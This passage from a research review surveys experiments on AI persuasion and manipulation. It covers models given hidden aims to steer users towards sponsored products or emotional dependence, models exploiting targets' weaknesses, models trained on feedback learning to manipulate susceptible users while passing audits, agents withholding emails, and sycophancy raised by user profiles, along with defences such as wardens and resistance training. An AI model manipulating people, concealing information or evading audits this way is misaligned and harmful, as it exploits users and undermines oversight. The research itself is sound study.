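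Training might change that, as it did for ToMAP's persuader, but the evidence from people is mixed. When Hackenburg and colleagues used their reply-selection method with Llama models, personal data added about 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the models they had tuned themselves without that method. With commercial models in the third experiment, personal data added less with the method (0.35 points) than without it (0.77). The newest models in these trials date from early 2025, and a current model may be better at working out which argument a particular person hasn't considered.

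## Experiments that measure manipulation directly

Using personal data to persuade people can be harmful even when it has little effect on their opinions. A model could use the data to frighten or flatter someone and still move them no further than an honest message would. It could also move them just as far, but towards something bad for them. Experiments on manipulation therefore look at the sender's aims and methods as well as the change in opinion.

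A sender may have a harmful aim because its instructions include one or because training unintentionally produced one. Experiments that assign the aim show what a model would do for an unscrupulous operator, while experiments that don't assign one are a better guide to what ordinary users might encounter.

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues, who call their taxonomy of manipulation PUPPET, ran the closest thing to a direct test on people. The 1,035 participants, from the UK and the US, each picked an everyday question about money, health, work, privacy or a relationship and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100.

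For about a third of participants, GPT-4o had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering them towards sponsored products, making them emotionally dependent on it or drawing out sensitive details. For another third, it had a prosocial version of these aims, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives or encouraging people to seek support offline. The rest talked to a neutral assistant. Within each group, half of the conversations used a profile of the participant, with their demographics, personality, moral values, life goals and initial belief rating. The prompt required GPT-4o to use the profile but never mention it.

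The table gives the average change in belief, with positive numbers for changes toward the hidden aim. The bottom row is only a rough comparison, since the neutral assistant had no aim.

| GPT-4o's hidden aim | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| None | 3.45 | −0.50 |

When GPT-4o had a harmful aim, it moved people by about 10 points whether or not it had their profile. Averaged over the harmful and prosocial aims, the profile added 1.5 points, which isn't statistically significant. A simple calculation from the reported figures puts the profile's true effect between −1.7 and 4.8 points, so the study was too small to detect a gain like the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. It does show that a model can steer people towards a harmful aim knowing only what they say in the conversation.

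If anything, the design favoured the assistant with the profile. The generic assistant had instructions not to use what it knew about the user, which seem to cover anything the user had just told it. Human raters also noticed the difference in personalisation, scoring conversations with the profile 3.8 out of 5 on average and those without it 2.0.

Harmful aims probably did better than prosocial ones because, as Shen and colleagues suggest, many people already agreed with the prosocial statements, so a well-meaning assistant could hardly increase their agreement. The result is therefore weak evidence that bad advice is inherently more persuasive than good advice.

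### Manipulative wording and changes of belief

Shen and colleagues tried several existing methods of detecting manipulation, and none tracked changes in belief well. An auditor who looks for manipulative language might therefore miss such an assistant.

They then asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.46 between the predicted and actual changes. But its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 15.7 for always predicting no change. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference, with GPT-4o's correlation falling to 0.45 and DeepSeek-V3.1's rising from 0.38 to 0.42. If a profile doesn't help a model predict who will change their mind, it is less surprising that it doesn't make the model more persuasive.

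People also find it hard to agree on what counts as a manipulative tactic. Two trained annotators agreed well on how far an assistant was pursuing a hidden aim, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though they rated only 17 conversations for this. They scored 0.47 on which tactic it was using in a given turn. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a follow-up that uses the harmful assistant without profiles, reports similar difficulty. Its two annotators agreed only moderately on a set of 100 replies, and a language model that classified the replies hardly agreed with them. An aim may be easier to recognise because the whole conversation keeps heading towards it, whereas a single remark that most people choose the premium option could be either pressure or information.

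### Whether manipulative tactics work

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured manipulative tactics and their effects separately. Their nine studies covered public policy, investment and health in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy or to put more money into a particular fund. In one condition, the prompt told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, the prompt gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

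The researchers recorded whether people changed their views and whether they then acted on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The petitions, funds and health supplements were all fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until afterwards.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative cues when it was prompted to use them, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparaging remarks about other people. The manipulative prompt was no more effective at changing views or getting people to act, though it occasionally helped in the other subjects. It did more to strengthen the views of people who already leaned towards the model's position on investments, and it changed more people's minds about supplements.

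People were less likely to move in the model's direction when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it. Still, telling the model not to deceive people did little to weaken its influence over them, at least on policy questions.

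The studies don't measure receiver surplus, so the harm from this influence is harder to judge. They counted a person whom the model talked into a steadier fund the same as one whom it talked into a riskier fund. They show how a model manipulates people it has little information about, but they have no matching condition in which it has more. They leave highly personalised manipulation to future work.

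### A persuader that can see weaknesses

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, varied what the persuader knew, although their targets were simulated. Their test, PersuSafety, has 472 tasks with harmful goals, such as selling a questionable financial plan, and 100 with neutral goals. GPT-4o played the targets, who could be emotionally sensitive, averse to conflict, gullible, anxious or resilient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the persuader's use of each of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (not used) to 2 (clearly used).

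All four models in this comparison used more unethical tactics when they could see the target's weaknesses. On harmful tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's overall score rose by 23%. Scores also rose when the goal was neutral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping. The models also adapted their tactics to the target. With harmful goals, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for manipulative emotional appeals when the target was emotionally sensitive and 1.12 when the target was resilient.

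A model's refusals of harmful tasks poorly predicted its behavior in the tasks it accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in the rest.

These differences are large, but besides information about the target, the persuader's prompt included a list of persuasion strategies and an instruction to choose among them with the target's weaknesses in mind. A model that followed this instruction would exploit the weaknesses, so the experiment can't show what it would have done with the same information but no such instruction. The paper is also unclear about whether the targets in the comparison condition had assigned weaknesses. One passage suggests they didn't, in which case the targets, as well as the persuader, may have behaved differently.

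Liu and colleagues don't report whether seeing their targets' weaknesses made persuaders more successful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.43 out of 5 for effectiveness with emotionally sensitive targets and 3.27 with resilient ones. This difference shows only that some simulated targets were easier to persuade.

PersuSafety and PUPPET could both be right, because a model that can see someone's anxieties may exploit them without gaining much. But the sender does sometimes gain. Researchers reported in October 2026 that tying an offer to a user's private information made the user more likely to accept it.

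### Learning whom to manipulate

Training on users' approval can also give a model a bad aim, as Carroll and colleagues warned. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

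Learning to manipulate only susceptible users requires receiver conditioning, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an honest reply gets approval from any user 60% of the time. A manipulative reply gets approval from susceptible users 90% of the time but from other users only 20% of the time. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model must treat all users the same way, manipulation gets approval about 21% of the time, so training favours honesty. If the model can tell the users apart, it gets the most approval by manipulating the 2% and being honest with the rest. This raises its overall approval only from 60% to 60.6%. But training rewards replies in individual conversations, and in those with susceptible users the manipulative reply's approval rate is 30 percentage points higher.

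The model doesn't need a stored profile to target susceptible users, because they may reveal their susceptibility in what they write. Hiding profiles from the model would therefore not prevent this targeting.

Typical audits are likely to miss such behaviour. If the model manipulates every susceptible user and nobody else, its overall rate of manipulation is 2%, which could pass for occasional error. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users. An auditor who writes test questions in the voice of a sensible, sceptical user will never see the problem. A better audit would send the model pairs of conversations that differ only in signs of susceptibility and compare the replies.

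Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training and used another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

The users in that experiment were simulated, and real people may reward different replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings that developers can use for training. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The gap was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies, and almost disappeared in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries.

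Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. But when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So some real feedback rewards telling people what they want to hear, but the size of the reward depends on who gives the feedback and what question they answer.

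A language model that does the rating can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading rules. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Copies of a small Llama model trained on rules for 20 such values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on rules that favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase such agreement, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

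### Agreeing with a familiar user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how a user's profile affects a model with no assigned aim. They measured *inappropriate agreement*, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Their test has 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional character and designed to invite such agreement. Fourteen models answered each message both without context and after various kinds of context. The conversations in the table are about 32,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a short novel.

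| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The character's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a conversation with the same character | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A conversation with a character, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

With no added context, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so the profile raised the rate by nearly a third. A profile of a different character made little difference, so the models must have been connecting the profile to the message, not just becoming more agreeable whenever they saw one. Part of the increase may have been reasonable, because a profile can make a claim more credible, as when a claim about hospitals comes from a nurse. The claims were judged in advance, so the test didn't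 account for this.

The matching profile made all 14 models more agreeable. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. The Claude models rarely agreed inappropriately to begin with. None of the 14 belongs to the current generation, so newer models may be less sensitive to profiles.

Even without a profile, the models responded to what they could tell about the user from a single message. They agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the message suggested that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, and 14% of the time when the user seemed open to it. This difference is about three times as large as the effect of the profile.

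Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. The model isn't steering the user towards a goal of its own, so accounts that require an intention to hide the influence would probably exclude it. Klenk's account fits better because it requires only a disregard for genuine reasons. In the database case, a model that had read the receiver's enthusiastic notes about the new system might simply agree that the records would be safe.

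### Five days with a personalised assistant

A model that agrees with the user more doesn't necessarily influence them more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant remembered earlier conversations, and another's had a summary of a long survey that the person had filled in. The control group's assistant had only that day's conversation to draw on. None of the assistants had a hidden aim. The researchers also told them not to heighten people's emotions, which the assistant had sometimes done in a pilot.

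People noticed the personalisation but were mostly unaffected by it. They felt no closer to a personalised assistant than to an ordinary one, and had no more regret about what they had shared. All three groups felt closer to their assistant and found it more useful as the days passed, so familiarity affected their views more than personal data did.

On the first day, people with a personalised assistant were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. The assistant with memory had nothing to remember yet, so knowledge of the user can't have caused the difference in that group, and it may not have in the survey group either. The researchers point out that the assistant with memory already had instructions to personalise its replies, which may explain the difference. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had roughly halved.

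In a final task, participants suggested unusual uses for a household object, and the assistant offered them both plausible and impossible ideas. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ideas, by about 0.5 per person, which could mean either greater trust or better judgement.

Disclosures of personal information per conversation also grew faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 a day compared with 0.16 in the control group. People's own reports of how much they had shared showed no such difference. If the effect is real, an assistant with memory gradually learns more about its user than one without, and a later owner with worse intentions would inherit that information. But this comparison and the one about plausible ideas were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct them for the many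 outcomes they tested. The trial was designed to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

### Manipulation between agents

Experiments on models dealing with other agents have mostly varied the sender's reasons to manipulate, not its knowledge of the receiver. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six settings. In one setting, two agents divide 100 tokens according to how much each claims to value them. In another, a seller answers a buyer's questions about a product that may be faulty. The researchers varied whether the prompt forbade or permitted manipulation, what the model stood to gain or lose, and the difficulty of the task.

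A model's rank for manipulation in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. Across the first five settings, the average correlation was 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least as a seller. Claude Opus 5.5 was similarly inconsistent across the trading and bargaining games.

However, 0.055 probably overstates the inconsistency. A single rank correlation across only six models is very imprecise. The measure of manipulation also differs between settings: false statements in the sale, tokens kept back from a common fund in a village game, and changes in jurors' beliefs in the debate. A model could keep back its tokens without misleading anyone.

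The causes of manipulation also varied with what the model had to misrepresent. Task difficulty mattered most for facts, while permission and incentives mattered most for the model's own plans or claims on a resource. In the debate, difficulty meant how far the three jurors' starting beliefs were from the false side. Those beliefs affected the result about four times as strongly as the debater's incentives did. This is broadly what we would expect from Bayesian persuasion, but Zaman and colleagues didn't test whether a debater that knew the jurors' beliefs would have done better.

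Their sixth setting is the most like the database case. An agent sorts 20 emails for a product manager whose preferences it knows, and decides which ones the manager will see. The agent also has a hidden instruction saying that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, will count against its performance. It can satisfy this instruction without lying, and the manager is unlikely to notice because nothing shows that an email was withheld.

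When the prompt permitted manipulation, four of the six models wrongly held back emails on the sensitive topic over 25 percentage points more often than other emails. The Claude model almost never did so under any prompt. Every agent could see the manager's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding them would have reduced the suppression. An agent needs some idea of those preferences to sort the emails properly.

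## How much a cooperative sender needs to know, and what can be withheld

Any limit on what senders know about receivers loses some useful communication. How much is lost depends on how much the withheld knowledge would have helped a well-meaning sender. Recent experiments with cooperating AI agents suggest that knowing the receiver's question helps a lot, and knowing which model will read the answer helps much less.

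### Sending only what answers a question

In CacheBack, built by Rossi and colleagues, the receiver sends the sender only its question. As a language model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each position in the text (roughly each word) and uses them when it writes. This store is called the KV cache. Copies of the same model can pass these numbers to each other instead of writing messages, but the full cache for a text of 120,000 tokens takes up nearly 18 gigabytes with one small model, Qwen 3 8B, and the receiver may not have room for so many positions.

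CacheBack therefore sends only part of the store. The sender first reads its documents without knowing what the receiver will ask. The receiver then sends a short query, and the sender runs it against the stored numbers to measure the attention from each word of the query to each position. CacheBack turns these measurements into one score per position and ranks blocks of 16 neighbouring positions by their average score. It keeps the highest-scoring blocks up to a limit, which is one position in eight at 8-fold compression. The receiver adds the selected positions to its own prompt and writes its answer.

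Averaging attention over the words of the query would miss positions that answer only one part of it. CacheBack multiplies the average by C², where C measures how unevenly the attention is spread across the words. In the simplest case, C is 1 plus the variance divided by the square of the mean. Suppose a query has four words, whose attention to position A is 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, and whose attention to position B is 0.2 each. B has the higher average, 0.2 against 0.15. But C is 4 for A and 1 for B, so A scores 2.4 and B scores 0.2.

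On 13 test questions, with the largest model and 8-fold compression, CacheBack kept 93% of the evidence the receiver needed. The best method that ignored the receiver kept 68%. Rossi and colleagues then ran 50 questions from FanOutQA, a test that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, with three senders reading different pages. Using Qwen 3 8B, the receiver got 55.3% of the questions fully right, 14.7 percentage points more than with written messages (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 28.0). But the senders of the written messages had the same question, so this gain comes from the form of the message and doesn't measure the value of knowing the question.

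Another of their tests does measure that value. When they replaced the query with an unrelated one about a small-business loan, accuracy at 16-fold compression fell from 46% to 23%. Two other models had room for everything. Ministral 3 14B did worse with everything (44%) than with the best quarter (59%), while Gemma 4 12B did slightly better (62% against 59%). So using the question to choose what to send can sometimes reduce distraction for the receiver as well as save space.

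The sender never sees what the receiver believes, what it wants or how sure it needs to be. In the database case, the receiver could ask whether records might go missing, and the sender would return the trial results, including the outage. But it probably wouldn't return the licence fee increase, because the receiver hadn't thought to ask about costs. A considerate sender that saw the notes could have noticed that omission. A broader query, such as whether to migrate at all, might also return the fee increase. Rossi and colleagues used such a query, giving the whole task.

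It also helps a sender to know whether the receiver has already read the source. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided a model's KV cache into 288 groups and blanked out most of them before passing it to a copy of the model. When the copy could also read the original maths problem, it got 88.3% of answers right with only 10 groups, compared with 91.7% with all of them. When it couldn't, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. This isn't surprising, since a copy that can read the problem can do much of the work itself. But it means that knowing one yes-or-no fact about the receiver can let a sender send much less, without learning anything about the receiver's goals.

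### Knowing which model will read the message

Different models can read the same message differently, which could be a reason to tell the sender more about the receiver. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same questions and asked each to pick the intended task from a short list. The wrong option was a close misreading, such as treating a request for a particular thing as a request for its category. Misreading rates ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano, but most of Nemotron's excess came from a tendency to choose the last option.

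The researchers then had a model rewrite 1,579 of the questions, with guidance on which features of the wording tended to mislead the likely receiver. Misreadings fell from 4.16% to 2.31%, compared with 3.85% after a general instruction to rewrite. Nearly all the guided rewrites kept the original text and added a line stating what kind of answer the question called for. The added line helped all five receivers, so telling the sender which model it was writing to barely changed the result (2.30%).

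Yang and colleagues explain this by proving that information about the receiver helps the sender only if it changes which message is best. Suppose one wording misleads 10% of one kind of receiver and 2% of another, and a second wording misleads 5% and 1%. The receivers differ a lot, but the second wording is better for both, so a cooperative sender gains nothing by finding out which kind it has. For a self-interested sender, the best message often does depend on the receiver, as it did in the threshold example from Section 2, where it changed with the receiver's threshold.

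This study used short, factual questions, and its receivers differed only in which model they were. The receiver's existing beliefs could matter more to a helpful sender in a long handover between agents.

### When a receiver can keep its question to itself

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, by Chu and Shen (2026), examines why agents that hold all the necessary facts between them still reach wrong decisions. In one task, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector was delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match. Exchanging those estimates doesn't help, so they have to exchange the facts. In a more detailed version with capacities and temperatures, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. A receiver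 can also check facts, which is another reason for it to prefer them to conclusions.

In a second task, one agent has an error code and another has a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With messages limited to 64 tokens, Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the first agent sent its code before the second replied, but only 74 when the second agent had to write without knowing the code. Knowing the code no longer gave an advantage when a program compressed the manual, because the whole manual then fitted into one message.

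A receiver can sometimes keep its question private if the sender can send everything, but the receiver then has more work to do. With a packed manual of 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and it needed eight times the reasoning allowance to find all 25. Asking first can also fail. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, failed to send the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

### What a question gives away

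Cooperating agents lose little by sharing only the question, but a question can reveal exactly what a self-interested sender wants to know. A phone buyer who asks about the camera has told the seller which attribute matters. If the camera is bad, the seller can still describe the battery instead, but that answer looks evasive because the buyer knows the seller is aware of what matters. Asking the question therefore gives unwary buyers much of the suspicion they would otherwise lack. The question doesn't reveal the buyer's threshold, though a seller who deals with the same buyer repeatedly may learn it from the buyer's choices.

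Rossi and colleagues tested only senders that shared the receiver's goal. CacheBack uses a fixed formula to select what to send. If the sender actually follows the formula, it has less room to choose convenient facts than when it writes a summary. But people can't read the message, so an auditor would find it harder to check than text.

### Withholding the profile

A stricter rule would withhold a user's profile from a model whenever the model's job is to correct the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues in effect tested this rule for assistants with no assigned aim, and found that a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. But the rule would also withhold relevant facts, such as a patient's age. A system might avoid some of this loss by having one model judge the claim without the profile and another use the profile only to explain the verdict.

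There is less evidence that withholding a profile stops a sender that means harm. The assistants with harmful aims in PUPPET did about as well without a profile as with one. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 120 people made decisions about hiring, file access, business strategy and investment with an AI adviser. In two of each participant's four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund. In one of those two, it could also see the participant's personality scores and experience with chatbots, programming and investing. The profile's effect on the adviser's success ranged from −19 points in hiring to +20 in business strategy. No difference was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out that the profile gave the adviser a useful advantage.

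### Warnings and second opinions

Telling receivers what a sender knows and wants should make them wary, but it barely helped Barron and Fries's investors, who also distrusted honest advice. Consent rules, which also alert people, can even leave wary buyers worse off.

AI agents may have more to gain from a warning. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models an adviser, GPT-5, that saw everything they saw and also knew the right answer. The models had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, choose the best of several online listings, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, they succeeded on about 70% of tasks. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by 41 points on average, while good advice raised it to 91%. Robinson and colleagues report that making agents aware of the adviser's intentions can help them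 recover. Outside an experiment, though, a receiver rarely has a reliable description of the sender's intentions.

A second opinion doesn't require that. In the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues, some participants also had a *warden*, a weaker model that read the conversation and could send them private advice after each of the adviser's messages. Wardens cut the success rate of advisers with hidden goals from 65.4% to 30.4%. They also cut the success rate of honest advisers by 8.6 points. In hiring decisions, for example, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering.

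The 35-point drop is an average over equal numbers of conversations with and without a profile. If the warden had no effect on advisers that could see a profile, it would have had to lower the success of advisers that couldn't by about 70 points. That would be strange, so the warden probably helped against both.

A warden needs no interest in the decision, but a rival sender usually has one. That interest can be useful because it gives the rival a reason to point out what the first sender left out. People with mainstream views on COVID-19 abandoned a right answer less than half as often after hearing two AI debaters as after hearing one adviser, though the experiment did not compare informed debaters with uninformed ones. In theory, rivals can protect even unwary buyers when all the sellers have the buyer's data, as long as their products are similar. But an agent that reads a message from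 a single colleague may have no rival sender to consult, and a second source that shares the first one's interests would add little.

### Training receivers to resist and to accept

Developers can also try to make the receiver harder to mislead, but a receiver trained only to resist persuasion may reject good advice too. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn, so that each conversation branched. A program gave each reply a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using equal numbers of cases where the better reply resisted persuasion and where it accepted it.

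The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent. The first two columns come from conversations in which another agent argues for a wrong answer or a right one. The last column comes from a separate test with false claims, where lower is better.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Adopted misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| Only to resist | 50.7 | 13.7 | 15.1 |
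| Only to accept | 41.7 | 66.2 | 85.8 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 22.7 |

The model trained to resist scored best in the last column, but it rejected most corrections and in some runs refused to answer questions at all. The model with balanced training was slightly less resistant to misinformation and did better on everything else.

Later attempts have had mixed results. When Llama-3.1-8B was put under misleading pressure on safety questions, a similar balanced method in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* raised its accuracy from 4% to 77%. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained models on examples of their own failures. GPT-4o-mini then held firm in 98.6% of cases and Mistral 7B in 79.3%, up from 35.7%, but two other Llama models stayed below 14%. Since Llama models responded well to balanced training, the method may matter as much as the model. Huang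 and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence, hoping to steady them, but this made them give way sooner.

None of these persuaders had a profile of the receiver, and the training might not work as well against a sender that knows what the receiver doesn't. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that one of their trained models switched answers when it already considered the new answer likely and its old one unlikely. This works for trivia, where the model has usually seen the right answer before. In the database case, the receiver has no prior knowledge of the 40 trials to check the sender's account against, and the selective message contains nothing false.

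Robinson and colleagues' remedy works without retraining the receiver. Asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, all six models rated harmful advice negatively on average and good advice positively. The agents could apparently tell the difference but often failed to act on it. The researchers therefore added a program that collects these ratings, uses Bayes's rule to update an estimate of how helpful the adviser is, and compares that estimate with the agent's own ability before deciding whether to follow the advice. With the program, agents given malicious advice performed about as well as they did with no advice, and agents given good advice kept most of its benefit. The tests covered only 24 tasks across the three settings, and in each an agent that looked carefully could see the harmful option.

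Whoever trains the sender can instead try to improve its methods. According to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that accounts for how the model persuades can together make a persuader both better behaved and more persuasive. A receiver can't control this training and usually can't verify it.

### Limiting what the receiver can be moved to do

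A receiver can also limit how often it will do what the sender wants. Su and colleagues open with the example of a professor who recommends two students equally strongly, but admits which is stronger once the hiring department says it can interview only one. Their theorem covers decisions with two states of the world and two actions, and assumes a committed sender that is partly aligned with the receiver, meaning it prefers accepted proposals to be good and refused ones to be bad. A tighter cap on how often the receiver accepts then never makes the receiver worse off, as long as the cap leaves room for every good proposal.

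The lenient receiver from Section 2, with a threshold of 0.4, illustrates this. Proposals are good with probability 0.3. Without a cap, a sender that knows the threshold gets 75% of proposals accepted and leaves the receiver no surplus. If the receiver may accept only a share c of proposals, the sender includes all the good ones first and fills the rest of the share with bad ones, so the receiver's surplus is 0.3 × 0.6 − (c − 0.3) × 0.4, or 0.3 − 0.4c. With a cap of 0.5, the surplus is 0.1. With a cap of 0.3, it is 0.18, the same as with complete information. A tighter cap would make the receiver turn down good proposals, and at 0.2 the surplus would fall to 0.12.

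Partial alignment matters here. An adviser that earns a larger commission on bad proposals could respond to a cap of one half by holding back a third of the good ones. Of every 100 proposals, the receiver would accept 20 good and 30 bad, which is exactly its break-even point, and the cap would gain it nothing. (Su and colleagues give an example in which such a sender makes the capped receiver slightly worse off, but only because their uncapped sender stops short of its own best rule.)

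With three states and three actions, a cap can harm the receiver even when the sender is partly aligned. Su and colleagues' example, recast as a database decision, has three equally likely cases, in which it is best to migrate all, some or none of the records. The sender gains most from a full migration. Without a cap, it recommends a full migration in the first two cases and honestly recommends none in the third, and the receiver's average payoff is 3. If the receiver may migrate everything only half the time, the sender can recommend a full migration in only part of the second case. It recommends a partial migration in the rest of that case and in half of the third, where it used to be honest, and the receiver's average payoff falls to 2.83.

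Limits on permissions have a simpler benefit that doesn't depend on how the sender responds. In the warden trial's file-access decisions, people with a warden often offered to upload particular files instead of opening a whole folder to the assistant. An agent allowed to share only particular files can't share the whole folder, however persuasive the request.

### Which protections have faced an informed sender

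A protection that works against a stranger may fail against a sender that knows the receiver well. The table shows what senders knew about the receiver in the evidence for each protection.

| Protection | Senders it has faced | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing only the question | Cooperative ones | Misses facts the receiver didn't think to ask about |
| Withholding the profile | Ones with hidden aims, both with and without a profile | Loses relevant facts about the person |
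| Disclosing the sender's aim | Advisers that saw the receiver's data or situation | Makes people distrust honest advice |
| A warden | Advisers with hidden goals, half of them with a profile | Makes honest advisers less successful |
| Rival senders | In theory, sellers that all have the buyer's data | Needs a second sender with different interests |
| Balanced resistance training | Persuaders without a profile | Gives up some resistance to misinformation |
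| Rating the adviser's advice | An adviser that saw the agent's situation and knew the answer | Loses some of the benefit of good advice |
| Capping what the receiver does | In theory, a sender that knows its payoffs | Can make advice worse with three or more options |

The experiments on sharing only the question and on resistance training therefore don't show how well either would work against a hostile sender that knows the receiver. Studies have tested wardens, disclosure and the rating of advice against informed senders, while the case for caps rests on a theorem.

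Even where the sender was informed, the experiments mostly don't show whether its knowledge weakened the protection. Testing this requires varying the sender's knowledge and the protection in the same experiment. Wachowiak and colleagues did so, testing advisers with and without a profile, and with and without a warden, but their two statistical models estimate the effects of the profile and the warden separately. With 120 participants, they could have detected only a very large difference in how well the warden worked against advisers that had a profile and those that didn't.
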